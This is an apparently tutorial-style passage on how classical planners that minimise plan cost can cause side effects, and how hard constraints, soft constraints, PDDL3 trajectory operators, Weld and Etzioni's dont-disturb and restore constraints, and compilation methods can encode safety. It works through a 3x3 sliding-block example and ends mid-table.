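# Encoding safety constraints in planners that minimise plan length or cost

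## Planning as a search for the cheapest route to a goal

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, a set of available actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Usually many sequences would reach it, and planners most commonly choose between them by cost, which in the simplest case is the number of actions.

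Safety constraints are further conditions that rule out plans containing certain actions or passing through certain situations. They matter because a planner that minimises cost compares plans only on cost. If the lowest-cost plan breaks something that neither the goal nor the costs take into account, the planner still returns that plan.

A puzzle on a board of three columns and three rows is enough to show this. Each cell has coordinates (column, row), counted from the left and from the bottom. A red block stands at (1,1) and a fragile block at (2,1). The other seven cells are empty.

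| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | |
| Row 2 | | | |
| Row 1 | red | fragile | goal for red |

Each move slides one of the two blocks up, down, left or right into an adjacent empty cell, at a cost of 1. The goal is to have the red block at (3,1), and the fragile block is directly in the way.

### States, actions and plans

Most planning research describes problems in a format that goes back to STRIPS, a robot problem solver developed at the Stanford Research Institute. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) gave every action a precondition that must hold before it can take place, an add list of facts that become true, and a delete list of facts that stop being true. An earlier system had needed separate axioms for everything an action left unchanged, such as an axiom stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes listed only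 the changes and assumed that every other fact persisted.

The modern definition is compact. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) gives a typical version, in which a planning task consists of four sets, ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

- F is a finite set of atoms, which are facts that can be true or false. A state is the subset of F that is true at a given moment.
- I is the initial state.
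- A is the set of actions. Each action a has a precondition pre(a), an add list add(a) and a delete list del(a), all of them subsets of F.
- G is the goal, also a subset of F. Any state that contains all of G is a goal state.

An action a is applicable in a state s if pre(a) ⊆ s. Applying it removes the atoms in del(a) and then adds those in add(a), which produces the new state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

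The board needs 27 atoms. Nine give the possible positions of the red block, nine give those of the fragile block, and nine record whether each cell is empty. The action that slides the fragile block up from (2,1) has the precondition {fragile-at(2,1), empty(2,2)}. It deletes both atoms and adds fragile-at(2,2) and empty(2,1). There are 48 slide actions, since the board has 24 ordered pairs of neighbouring cells and either block can make each slide. The goal is a single atom, red-at(3,1).

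A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable in the state where it is taken and the last one leads to a goal state. A cost function assigns a cost to every action so that plans can be compared. *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning* (2024) uses the usual definition of a plan's cost, which is the sum of the costs of its actions. A plan is optimal if no other plan costs less. If several plans are optimal, the planner's tie-breaking rule picks one. These definitions are for classical planning, where a single agent knows the initial state completely and every action has exactly one possible result.

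### Two ways across the board

The table sets out the cheapest plan for the board beside the cheapest plan that never moves the fragile block.

| Move | Cheapest plan | Cheapest plan that leaves the fragile block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fragile (2,1) → (2,2) | red (1,1) → (1,2) |
| 2 | red (1,1) → (2,1) | red (1,2) → (2,2) |
| 3 | red (2,1) → (3,1) | red (2,2) → (3,2) |
| 4 | | red (3,2) → (3,1) |

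No plan can reach the goal in fewer than three moves. The red block has to get from column 1 to column 3, and a slide changes its column by at most one, so it must slide at least twice. A two-move plan would therefore have to slide the red block right twice, and the first slide would run into the fragile block.

The three-move plan is also the only one of its length. Each slide changes the sum of a block's column and row by one, so the red block needs an even number of slides to get from (1,1) to (3,1). In a three-move plan, that leaves two slides for the red block and one for the fragile block, which has to leave (2,1) before the red block arrives. The fragile block can't slide left, where the red block is, or right, onto the goal cell, so it has to slide up. Every optimal planner therefore moves the fragile block out of the way, whatever its tie-breaking rule.

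Now suppose the fragile block must stay put. The red block can no longer pass through (2,1), so it has to leave the bottom row and come back. That takes at least four slides: two to the right, one up and one down.

The added cost of the constraint is the cost of the best plan that respects it minus the cost of the best plan without it, which here is 4 − 3 = 1. The added cost can never be negative, because any plan that respects the constraint was already available without it. It would be infinite if the fragile block had started on the goal cell, (3,1), because no plan could then both reach the goal and leave the block alone.

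### A shortest path through a graph too large to write down

A planning problem can be represented as a graph with a point for every state and an arrow from one state to another wherever an action leads from the first to the second. Each arrow is labelled with the action's cost. A plan is then a path from the initial state to a goal state, and an optimal plan is a shortest path, meaning one with the lowest total cost.

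The graph for the 3 by 3 board has only 72 states, because the red block can be in any of nine cells and the fragile block in any of the remaining eight. But the number of states grows very fast with the size of the problem. Ten different blocks on a 5 by 5 board have about 12 trillion arrangements, while the STRIPS description of that board needs only 275 atoms. In general, n atoms allow up to 2ⁿ states.

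*Search Methods for Classical and Temporal Planning* (Rintanen, 2014) gives the standard result that deciding whether a classical planning problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. If the length of the plan has a polynomial bound, the problem becomes NP-complete, which is still hard in the worst case.

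Planners therefore build the graph as they go. They start from the initial state, apply the available actions to generate its successors, and continue from those. The aim is to reach a goal state long before generating the whole graph. Expanding a state means generating all its successors, and search methods differ mainly in the order in which they expand states.

Breadth-first search examines every state one move from the start, then every state two moves away, and so on. When all actions cost the same, the first goal state it reaches gives a shortest plan. On the board, it finds three states one move away and ten states two moves away, none of them with the red block at (3,1). It first finds a goal state three moves away, which confirms the counting argument.

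A* (pronounced "A star") uses an estimate of the remaining distance to avoid most of this work. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced it with the evaluation function

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to state n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from n to the nearest goal. The function h is the heuristic. A* keeps a list of open states, which it has generated but not yet expanded. It repeatedly takes the open state with the smallest f, and it stops when that state is a goal state.

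A heuristic is admissible if h(n) never exceeds the true remaining cost for any n. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael give the example of the straight-line distance between two cities, which is an admissible estimate of the driving distance because no road between them can be shorter. They proved that A* with an admissible heuristic finds an optimal path if one exists and every action costs at least some fixed positive amount.

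The main step of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose A* is about to stop at a goal state reached by a path whose cost exceeds the optimum, C. Some state on an optimal path is still open. Its g is exact and its h is not an overestimate, so its f is at most C. The goal state's f is greater than C, so A* would have chosen the state on the optimal path instead.

For the board, h can be the number of columns plus the number of rows between the red block and (3,1). This h is admissible because the red block needs at least that many slides, whatever else has to move. In the initial state, h is 2 and the true cost is 3.

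Expanding the initial state yields three successors. If the fragile block slides up or to the right, g is 1 and h is still 2, so f is 3. If the red block slides up, as in the careful plan, g is 1 but h rises to 3, so f is 4. Every later state on the three-move plan also has an f of 3. A* therefore follows that plan to the goal and stops after expanding between three and five states, depending on how it breaks ties. It never expands the state reached by the careful plan's first move.

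### What the objective leaves out

This procedure does not inherently favour disturbing the fragile block. If the fragile block starts at (2,2) instead, the optimal plan is two slides along the bottom row, which leaves it in place. The planner and objective are unchanged, but touching the block no longer saves a move. Harmless plans on one layout are therefore poor evidence about what the same planner will do on another.

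Neither the goal test nor the cost function accounts for the fragile block's safety. The goal test accepts all eight states with the red block at (3,1), wherever the fragile block ends up. The cost function assigns a cost of 1 to sliding either block. The planner therefore chooses a plan that slides the fragile block if it is even one move shorter than any plan that doesn't. The fragile block's value makes no difference, because it isn't represented in the problem.

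Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made the general version of this argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In their example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no weight, and that an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task. They were writing mainly about agents that learn from rewards, but the reasoning also applies to the board example, which involves no learning and where the advantage is one move.

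Planning researchers had raised the concern much earlier. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. It also describes a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that had no backup. Both plans achieve their goals, so they are correct by the planner's own criterion.

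The planner has complete information about the board, so ignorance does not explain what its plan does to the fragile block. The atom fragile-at(2,2) is part of the model, and the planner correctly predicts that it will be true at the end. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state that the goal did not explicitly require, which includes the fragile block's new position. The paper also notes that many planning models lack the symbols to represent side effects at all, because people design them by hand for one task. A planner with such a model could not avoid the harm even if instructed to. Better models remove that obstacle, but they do not make the planner prefer a plan that goes round the fragile block.

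The problem remains when a planner does not insist on the optimal plan. *Satisficing* planners accept plans that may not be optimal but still try to find shorter ones. In the *agile* setting, plan quality does not count at all, as *Bilevel MCTS for Amortized O(1) Node Selection in Classical Planning* (2025) explains. An agile planner might go round the fragile block, or it might push the block back and forth several times for no purpose. Minimising cost rules out such pointless disturbance, since every extra slide adds to the total, but it still allows disturbance that reduces the total cost.

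### Making the planner respect the block

The designer can change the outcome in three basic ways. The first is to forbid the disturbance with a hard constraint, a condition that every accepted plan must satisfy, however much this adds to the plan's cost. A hard constraint can rule out particular actions, states or whole sequences of states. A plan that reaches the goal and violates no hard constraint is a *compliant* plan, and on the board the lowest-cost compliant plan has four moves. Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" constraints are hard constraints. They override the goal, so if the only way to free disk space is to delete valuable files, the agent should refuse the request.

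The designer can instead use a soft constraint, which permits the disturbance but adds a penalty to the plan's cost. If the penalty is p for each slide of the fragile block, the three-move plan costs 3 + p and the careful plan still costs 4. The planner therefore chooses the careful plan only if p is greater than 1, the extra cost of the careful plan without the penalty. If p is exactly 1, the two plans tie.

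The designer can instead limit the disturbance with a budget, an upper bound on the total violation in a plan. A budget of zero slides has the same effect as forbidding them, while a budget of one allows the three-move plan again. Amodei and colleagues considered both a penalty on an agent's impact and a "budget" for it, and noted that either requires a formal definition of impact. That is easy on the board because someone has already decided to count only slides of the fragile block.

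Whichever method the designer chooses, the constraint has to be written in a form that a planner can process. The standard language for describing planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues meant it to express the "physics" of a domain (its facts, its actions and their effects) without advice on how to search (*PDDL*, 1998). Their first version included a field for safety constraints, but the organisers of the 2000 International Planning Competition left it out of their version along with other unused features, according to the competition's list of *PDDL papers*. Conditions on the course of a plan returned in 2006 with PDDL3, which added trajectory constraints (conditions on the whole sequence of states, such as "always" or "at most once") and soft constraints, called preferences.

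Two other forms turn the planning problem into a different kind of problem, for which good general-purpose solvers exist. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Rintanen describes a formula with a separate copy of every atom for each time step, up to a chosen number of steps called the horizon. The formula is satisfiable exactly when a plan of that length exists. For the board, the formulas for horizons 0, 1 and 2 have no solution, and the formula for horizon 3 has one, the shove.

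Integer linear programming (ILP) minimises a linear objective over whole-number variables subject to linear inequalities. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) uses ILP to trim existing plans. Its formulation follows the usual pattern, with a 0-or-1 variable for each fact and each action at each step, and linear constraints that tie actions to their preconditions and effects. *Optiplan* (2011) describes numeric constraints and linear objectives as natural strengths of ILP. For example, limiting the number of times the fragile block is slid takes one inequality, which keeps the sum of the variables for those slides at or below the limit.

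## Forbidden actions, forbidden states and forbidden sequences

A designer who wants to protect the fragile block with a hard constraint can forbid actions, states or sequences of states, and the choice affects which plans remain.

### Three constraints on the board

A plan with actions a₁, …, aₙ starts in the initial state s₀ and passes through the states s₁, …, sₙ. Each action aᵢ turns sᵢ₋₁ into sᵢ.

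A *forbidden action* must not appear in the plan, whatever its result. "Never slide the fragile block" forbids 24 of the 48 slides. The planner can remove these from its list of actions, and the lowest-cost plan left is the four-move route round the block.

A *forbidden state* satisfies some condition φ that must be false throughout the plan. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, call φ an avoid condition and require it to be false in the initial state as well as every later one. For "the fragile block is never in the centre", φ is the atom fragile-at(2,2). The three-move plan breaks this rule with its first move. Three four-move plans obey it. One is the careful plan, which never touches the fragile block. The other two slide the fragile block right, onto the goal cell, and then up to (3,2), while the red block follows along the bottom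 row. They differ only in whether the red block makes its first slide before or after the fragile block goes up. All three plans have the same cost, so an optimal planner may return any of them. The state constraint is therefore too weak if the designer wanted the fragile block left alone.

A *trajectory constraint* is a condition on the whole sequence of states. Suppose the board also has a gate, open at the start, and an action costing 1 that shuts it. The constraint "red moves only after the gate is shut" then means that whenever the red block is away from (1,1), the gate was shut in some earlier state. The lowest-cost plan that satisfies this constraint shuts the gate and then makes the same three moves as before, for a total cost of 4.

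### Turning one kind of constraint into another

The fragile block can enter the centre only by sliding in from one of the four neighbouring cells. Forbidding those four actions therefore has the same effect as forbidding every state with the block in the centre, provided the block does not start there.

This simple swap fails when the condition combines several facts. Under the rule "the red block is never in the cell directly above the fragile block", sliding the red block from (1,2) to (2,2) is forbidden if the fragile block is at (2,1), but allowed if it is at (3,3). Deleting the slide altogether would forbid too much, so the planner has to check the state that the action would produce. *Combined Task and Motion Planning as Classical AI Planning* (Ferrer-Mestres, Francès and Geffner, 2016) therefore treats state constraints as implicit preconditions, so an action is applicable only if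 the resulting state satisfies them. The paper distinguishes these constraints from state invariants, which already hold in every reachable state. For example, "the two blocks never share a cell" is an invariant because a block can slide only into an empty cell, so adding it as a constraint would remove no plans.

A ban on an action can also be written as a constraint on states. If the fragile block starts at (2,1), "never slide the fragile block" is equivalent to "the fragile block is at (2,1) in every state", since sliding the block is the only way to change its position. If the block starts at (2,2) instead, the initial state violates this constraint and the problem becomes unsolvable, even though the red block could reach its goal in two slides along the bottom row without touching the fragile block. "The fragile block is never in the centre" fails for the same reason.

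Some constraints on actions cannot be expressed as constraints on states. Suppose the planner could slide the fragile block with a gentle push or a hard shove, and the model gave both the same effects. Two plans that differed only in this choice would pass through identical states, so no condition on states could forbid just the hard shove. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2022) gives an example with three actions. Actions a₁ and a₂ make the same fact true, and a₃ uses that fact to reach the goal. The plans ⟨a₁, a₃⟩ and ⟨a₂, a₃⟩ generate the same states, but only the second satisfies the constraint "use a₂ at some point". To express that constraint on states, the designer would have to extend the model with a fact that records the use of a₂.

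Whether a sequence constraint reduces to a state constraint also depends on the model. If nothing can reopen the gate, "red moves only after the gate is shut" is the same as forbidding every state in which the red block has left (1,1) and the gate is open. If the planner can reopen the gate, the sequence constraint lets it shut the gate, open it again and then move the red block, but the state constraint does not. In general, a trajectory constraint becomes a condition on single states once the model includes facts that record the relevant history, such as "the gate has been shut".

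### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists who verify programs divide constraints on sequences differently, by when a violation can be detected. A *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that some good thing eventually does. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider gave the general definition of liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985).

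They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops, and a property P as a set of such sequences. The definitions are:

- P is a safety property if every sequence that is not in P has a finite prefix (an opening stretch) with no continuation in P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in P.

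A safety violation occurs at an identifiable point in a plan, and no later action can repair it. "The fragile block is never in the centre" is a safety property. The first move of the three-move plan violates it, so a planner can discard every plan that begins with that move. "The gate is shut at some point" is a liveness property. A partial plan that has not yet shut the gate has not violated this property, because a later action may still shut it. The failure becomes certain only when the plan is complete.

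Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness covers every sequence of states, including those that no available action could produce. Shutting the gate eventually is therefore a liveness requirement even if the gate's latch can break permanently, in which case a partial plan may already have made the requirement impossible to meet. Recognising such cases requires knowledge of the actions as well as the constraint.

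Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The gate is eventually shut, and the red block stays at (1,1) until then" consists of a liveness property (the gate is eventually shut) and a safety property (the red block does not leave (1,1) before then). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is S, the smallest one that contains P. The liveness property is L, the set of all sequences that are in P or outside S. The sequences in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If some prefix had none, all its continuations would be in S but not in P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property containing P, which contradicts the choice of S.

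For a compliant plan, reaching the goal is a liveness requirement, and avoiding forbidden actions and states is a safety requirement. "Safety" is a technical term here, so an order to put out a fire is a liveness requirement, even though people's safety may depend on it.

### The PDDL3 operators

PDDL3 gave planners a common notation for such conditions. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, defined operators that apply to the sequence of states s₀, …, sₙ that a plan produces. In the table, φ and ψ are conditions on a single state.

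| Operator | Meaning | Example on the board |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | The fragile block is never in the centre |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | The gate is shut at some point |
| at-most-once φ | The states in which φ is true form at most one unbroken run | The fragile block may leave (2,1) but not return |
| sometime-before φ ψ | Whenever φ is true, ψ was true in a strictly earlier state | Red leaves (1,1) only after the gate is shut |
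| sometime-after φ ψ | Whenever φ is true, ψ is true in the same state or a later one | If the fragile block enters the centre, it later returns to (2,1) |

The arguments of sometime-before are easy to misread because the second one, ψ, is the condition that must hold first. In PDDL, the table's first example is `(always (not (fragile-at c2-2)))`, where `c2-2` is the centre cell.

*Always*, *at-most-once* and *sometime-before* express safety properties, and *sometime* and *sometime-after* express liveness properties. The initial state can already violate *always* or *sometime-before*. In *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025) check for this first and declare the problem unsolvable if they find a violation. The same five operators define the constraints in *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on planning problems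 written in ordinary language.

PDDL3 also has operators for deadlines and time windows, such as *within*, which requires a condition to become true within a given number of steps. Gerevini and Long kept the language small by not allowing nested operators. A designer can attach constraints to a single problem or to the domain, the description of actions that many problems share. Gerevini and Long suggested using the domain for safety conditions and operating procedures that every plan must respect even though nothing physical enforces them. One of their informal examples is a fragile block that must never have anything on top of it.

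A constraint that sounds sensible can exclude good plans. *Domain*, a guide to PDDL by Green, ChrisE2018 and Dolejsi, gives the example of a rule that a lorry may visit each location at most once. The rule prevents pointless trips but also excludes a plan in which the lorry delivers a package in a city and later returns there to buy cheap fuel for the journey home.

Constraints can also conflict. Suppose that whenever the fragile block is in the centre, one rule requires it to be elsewhere later, and whenever it is elsewhere, another requires it to be in the centre later. Each rule can be satisfied alone, but no finite plan satisfies both, because the last state breaks one of them. Bauer and Haslum (2010) gave a pair of PDDL3 constraints with this form in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*. They studied linear temporal logic, a more general language for conditions on sequences, assuming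 that a plan's last state repeats forever. Deciding whether any finite sequence of states satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete. The difficulty depends on the size of the formula, though, not on the rest of the planning problem, so a designer can run the check before planning starts.

Gerevini and Long restricted PDDL3 constraints to states, but acknowledged that statements about actions would also be useful. Bonassi and colleagues later applied the same five operators to actions. For example, "never slide the fragile block" becomes an *always* constraint that allows every action except sliding that block. They also added two operators. *Always-next* requires every action of one kind to be followed immediately by an action of another, and *pattern* requires certain actions to occur in a given order, possibly with others in between.

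An operator can change meaning when it is applied to actions instead of states. *At-most-once* lets a fact stay true for many steps but lets an action occur only once. Similarly, if the gate is shut from the start, the state version of "red moves only after the gate is shut" is satisfied immediately, but the action version still requires the plan to contain a shutting action before the red block's first slide. If the planner cannot shut a gate that is already shut and has no way to open it, no plan complies with the action version.

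Bonassi and colleagues tested action constraints mainly as advice to help the planner search. In 30 problems about moving crates into depots with hoists, their rules included a ban on lifting any crate twice. The planner LAMA solved all 30 problems with the rules and 20 without them. Bonassi and colleagues could not restate the rules as PDDL3 state constraints for two of the five domains they tested.

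### Forbidding new damage

Eleven years before PDDL3, Weld and Etzioni proposed a different way to write constraints. Their *dont-disturb* constraints protect whatever is true when the agent receives its instructions, but do not require anything that was false then to become true.

The constraint dont-disturb(C) takes a logical sentence C, whose variables stand for every object. Let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action, and let Cθ be C with particular objects put in place of its variables. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every choice of objects θ and every j from 1 to n,

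if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where ⊨ means "makes true". Each instance of C that is true initially must stay true after every action. Weld and Etzioni's example is a rule that all the files of a user called Gore should be protected from readers. The agent must not make any protected file readable, but if one file is already readable, it has no duty to protect it.

In PDDL3 terms, dont-disturb(C) adds an *always* constraint for each instance of C that is true at the start. It is therefore a safety property, and it avoids the problem with the centre cell. If the fragile block starts at (2,1), dont-disturb(¬fragile-at(2,2)) keeps it out of the centre. If the block starts in the centre, the constraint has no effect, and the planner can return the harmless two-move plan.

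Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because a plan with no actions changes nothing and so satisfies all of them. Two rules such as "always P" and "always not P" contradict each other, but dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P) together only forbid the agent from changing P. Weld and Etzioni note that consistency is undecidable for ordinary constraints in first-order logic, meaning that no algorithm can check it in every case. Dont-disturb constraints don't need this check, but they can still conflict with the goal. If the fragile block starts on the goal cell, dont-disturb(fragile-at(3,1)) makes the task impossible.

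### The violation test and its four repairs

Weld and Etzioni designed their method for planners that work backwards from the goal. Such a planner picks a subgoal that nothing in the plan achieves yet, adds an action that achieves it, and makes that action's preconditions into new subgoals. Before adding an action, the planner calls the function violation(E, C) for each of the action's effects E and each constraint C. The function returns the condition under which E would make C false. If the effect is ¬P and the constraint is "P or Q", it returns ¬Q, because making P false violates the constraint only when Q is also false. It returns *false* if there is no conflict and *true* if the conflict is certain.

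Their main example concerns the agent that has to free disk space. The constraint is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

which protects the condition that each file f either has a backup on tape or still exists. The agent considers the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a file. Its effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), so the function returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex): deletion breaks the rule if the paper has no backup. The planner then has four possible repairs.

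1. *Disavow* the effect. If it was already true in the initial state, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. That fails here, because the file exists at the start.
2. *Confront* the effect. Some effects occur only under a condition S, and the planner can add the subgoal of making S false when the action takes place. The deletion has no such condition, so this fails too.
3. *Evade* the violation. The planner makes sure that the condition returned by the function will be false after the action. Here that means copying the paper to tape before deleting it.
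4. *Refuse* to add the action, and go back to look for another way to achieve the subgoal.

The agent must therefore archive the paper first or find something else to delete. On the board, with dont-disturb(fragile-at(2,1)), the planner can only refuse to slide the fragile block up, because the slide would make the protected fact false. That effect was not true initially and is unconditional, and the constraint contains no alternative that the planner could make true. The planner has to take the red block round instead.

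The test takes little computation. Each call takes time O(ec), where e is the number of facts the action changes and c is the size of the constraint when written as a conjunction of "or" clauses. Disavowal takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, and refusal takes constant time. When an action's effect still contains undecided variables, the method remains safe but can be too cautious and may miss some acceptable plans.

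Weld and Etzioni's polynomial-time bound covers detecting a threat in a proposed action, but they could not give a similar bound for the whole search. Each refused action leaves the planner with fewer options, which may speed up the search, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or never stop. In the worst case, finding a safe plan remains as hard as planning in general.

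### Cleaning up afterwards

Dont-disturb is too strict for conditions that matter only at the end, such as a drawer that should be closed when the agent has finished with it. Weld and Etzioni's second constraint, restore(C), covers these cases. If Cθ is true in the initial state, it must be true again in the final state Wₙ, unless the goal G implies that it should be false:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

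Dont-disturb takes priority over the goal, which takes priority over restore, so an agent carries out an order even if doing so leaves a mess it cannot clean up.

Four plans for the board show how the constraints differ.

| Plan | Moves | Fragile block never in the centre | dont-disturb(fragile-at(2,1)) | restore(fragile-at(2,1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile up; red right, right | 3 | Violates | Violates | Violates |
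| Fragile up; red right, right; fragile down | 4 | Violates | Violates | Satisfies |
| Fragile right, up; red right, right | 4 | Satisfies | Violates | Violates |
| Red up, right, right, down | 4 | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |

With restore as the only constraint, two four-move plans tie for the lowest cost, so an optimal planner may return either. One moves the fragile block aside and puts it back, and the other never touches it.

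Weld and Etzioni's algorithm tends to produce plans that move the block and put it back. The planner first finds a plan that reaches the goal and satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, ignoring restore constraints. It then runs the violation test on each action's effects against the restore constraints, and adds a cleanup goal for anything that was true at the start and has become false. If the first phase produces the three-move plan, the second adds the final slide down. Cleanup actions can also make a mess, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner applies the same test to them. If it runs out of ways to achieve a cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and continues with the next.

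Because the phases are separate, the planner may choose an action in the first phase whose mess nothing can clean up, even though another action would have achieved the goal without any mess. Letting it revisit that choice would fix the problem, but it might then have to search through every way of reaching the goal. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they examined, which they attributed to most of the actions being reversible. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them can compress them again.

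A check on the final state also misses harm that occurs while the plan is running. Klassen and McIlraith (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, describe a plan for buying groceries that leaves the front door open during the trip and locks it on return. The final state is correct, but anyone could have walked in while the door was open. A restore constraint is wrong for a block that cracks when it is slid, because the crack remains after the block is back in place. The designer would have to represent the crack as a separate fact or use a dont-disturb constraint.

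### The limits Weld and Etzioni acknowledged

Weld and Etzioni offered their two constraints to illustrate the technical problems, and left open whether these constraints were the right way to represent harm. Their method makes the usual assumptions of classical planning and also assumes that only the agent changes the world. The definition of dont-disturb relies on this added assumption because it compares states without considering causes. If another person moved the fragile block, the definition would count the plan as a violation. Weld and Etzioni said the most important open problem was relaxing the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

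Some goals can't be reached without using up a resource. Forbidding any loss would rule out these goals, but permitting the loss would allow waste. Weld and Etzioni suggested a further constraint, *min-consume*, requiring the agent to use as little as possible. To satisfy it, however, the agent might have to compare every plan that reaches the goal, the kind of exhaustive search they had hoped to avoid.

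Both constraints also cover only what the agent does. Asimov's First Law, the fictional rule that inspired the paper, also forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered adding an argument to each constraint to specify whose actions it covers, so that an agent could also prevent damage by a particular user or by everyone. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying, because it would not know what other people were trying to do and might undo changes they wanted or tidy up while they were still working. They also thought that an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for danger elsewhere.

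## Writing constraints into the planning problem

Most planners accept only an initial state, a set of actions and a goal, so they have no place for a rule such as "the fragile block is never in the centre". Compilation rewrites the problem so that the rule becomes part of the actions and the goal. An unmodified planner can then solve the new problem, and its plan translates directly into a compliant plan for the original one. There are several ways to compile a rule, and this example is enough to compare them. Its forbidden condition, φ, is fragile-at(2,2).

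### A check before every action

The simplest method adds ¬φ ("not φ") to the precondition of every action and to the goal. Each of the 48 slides is then possible only when the fragile block is outside the centre.

The planner can still make the first move of the three-move plan, because the fragile block is at (2,1) when it slides up. But φ is true in the resulting state, so no slide is applicable and the planner has to try something else. The goal needs the extra condition because no action follows the last state. Without it, the planner could move the red block round and then slide the fragile block into the centre as its final move.

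Steinmetz and colleagues point out that the plans for the rewritten problem are exactly the compliant plans for the original. Every action keeps its cost, so the optimal plans are the lowest-cost compliant plans. But all 48 slides include the check, although only four can put the fragile block in the centre. The planner also generates each forbidden state before it finds that the state is a dead end.

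### A monitor that follows the plan

A monitor is a small automaton with a few locations and rules for moving between them as the plan passes from state to state. The rule about the centre needs two locations, "intact" and "broken". The monitor starts in "intact", stays there while φ is false, and moves to "broken" when φ is true. A plan may end only in an accepting location, and "intact" is the only one.

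The compiler (the program that rewrites the problem) stores the monitor's location in an extra variable and adds bookkeeping actions that update it. Further conditions make the planner alternate between a slide and an update. Once the monitor leaves "intact", no more slides are possible. Removing the bookkeeping actions from a finished plan leaves a compliant plan, and every compliant plan can be obtained this way.

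Steinmetz and colleagues add that the method preserves optimality if the bookkeeping actions cost 0. Suppose one plan has two actions and costs 5, while another has four actions and costs 4. If every action needs a bookkeeping action that costs 1, the totals become 7 and 8, and the planner picks the first plan even though the second originally cost less.

Monitors are more useful for rules about sequences. The rule "Red leaves (1,1) only after the gate is shut" needs a monitor with three locations, "waiting", "released" and "broken". From "waiting", the monitor moves to "broken" if the red block is away from (1,1), and to "released" if the red block is still there and the gate is shut. Once in "released", it stays there because the rule can no longer fail.

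*Planning with Temporally Extended Goals using Heuristic Search* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) presents a compiler that needs no bookkeeping actions. It gives each location its own fact, which the ordinary actions update through *conditional effects*, effects that occur only if a given condition holds when the action takes place.

An automaton can be exponentially larger than the rule it monitors. If a rule requires each of n facts to be true at some point, Baier and McIlraith's translation produces 2ⁿ locations, one for every subset of facts that may already have been true. They avoid this by building a separate two-location automaton for each fact and requiring all of them to accept. In their tests on 16 robot problems, the automata had 2 to 37 locations. The planner FF solved 13 of the compiled problems. TLPlan, which uses the temporal rule to discard partial plans but has no heuristic,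 solved 10.

### An axiom that names the danger

PDDL also has *derived predicates*, facts that no action changes directly. The planner works out their values in each state from rules called axioms. For the board, one axiom is enough:

`(:derived (avoid) (fragile-at c2-2))`

The compiler then adds "not avoid" to every precondition and to the goal. This leaves the compliant plans and their costs unchanged, as does adding ¬φ directly.

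An axiom helps little when φ is a single fact, but it lets the designer write a long condition once instead of copying it into every action. An axiom can also refer to itself. Suppose no heavy block may be anywhere above the fragile block in a tower. Block x is above block y if x is directly on y, or if x is directly on some block z that is above y. This definition covers towers of any height.

Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel (2005), in *In Defense of PDDL Axioms*, proved that any general way of removing axioms makes either the problem description or the shortest plan grow exponentially in the worst case. In their experiments, adding even a simple treatment of axioms to FF clearly worked better than running the original FF on problems with the axioms compiled away. The method therefore suits planners that support axioms, though their heuristics may not make good use of them.

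### Working backwards through an action

Regression finds out what must be true before an action for a given condition to be true afterwards. For a single fact f and an action a, the formula is

R(f, a) = Γ_f(a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(a))

where Γ_f(a) is the condition under which a makes f true, and Γ_¬f(a) is the condition under which a makes f false. In words, f is true after the action if the action makes it true, or if f was already true and the action does not make it false. To regress a longer condition, the compiler replaces each fact in it by this formula.

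The compiler enforces the rule about the centre by regressing φ through each slide and adding the negation of the result to the slide's precondition.

| Slides | R(φ, slide) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile block into the centre (4) | True | The slide can never take place |
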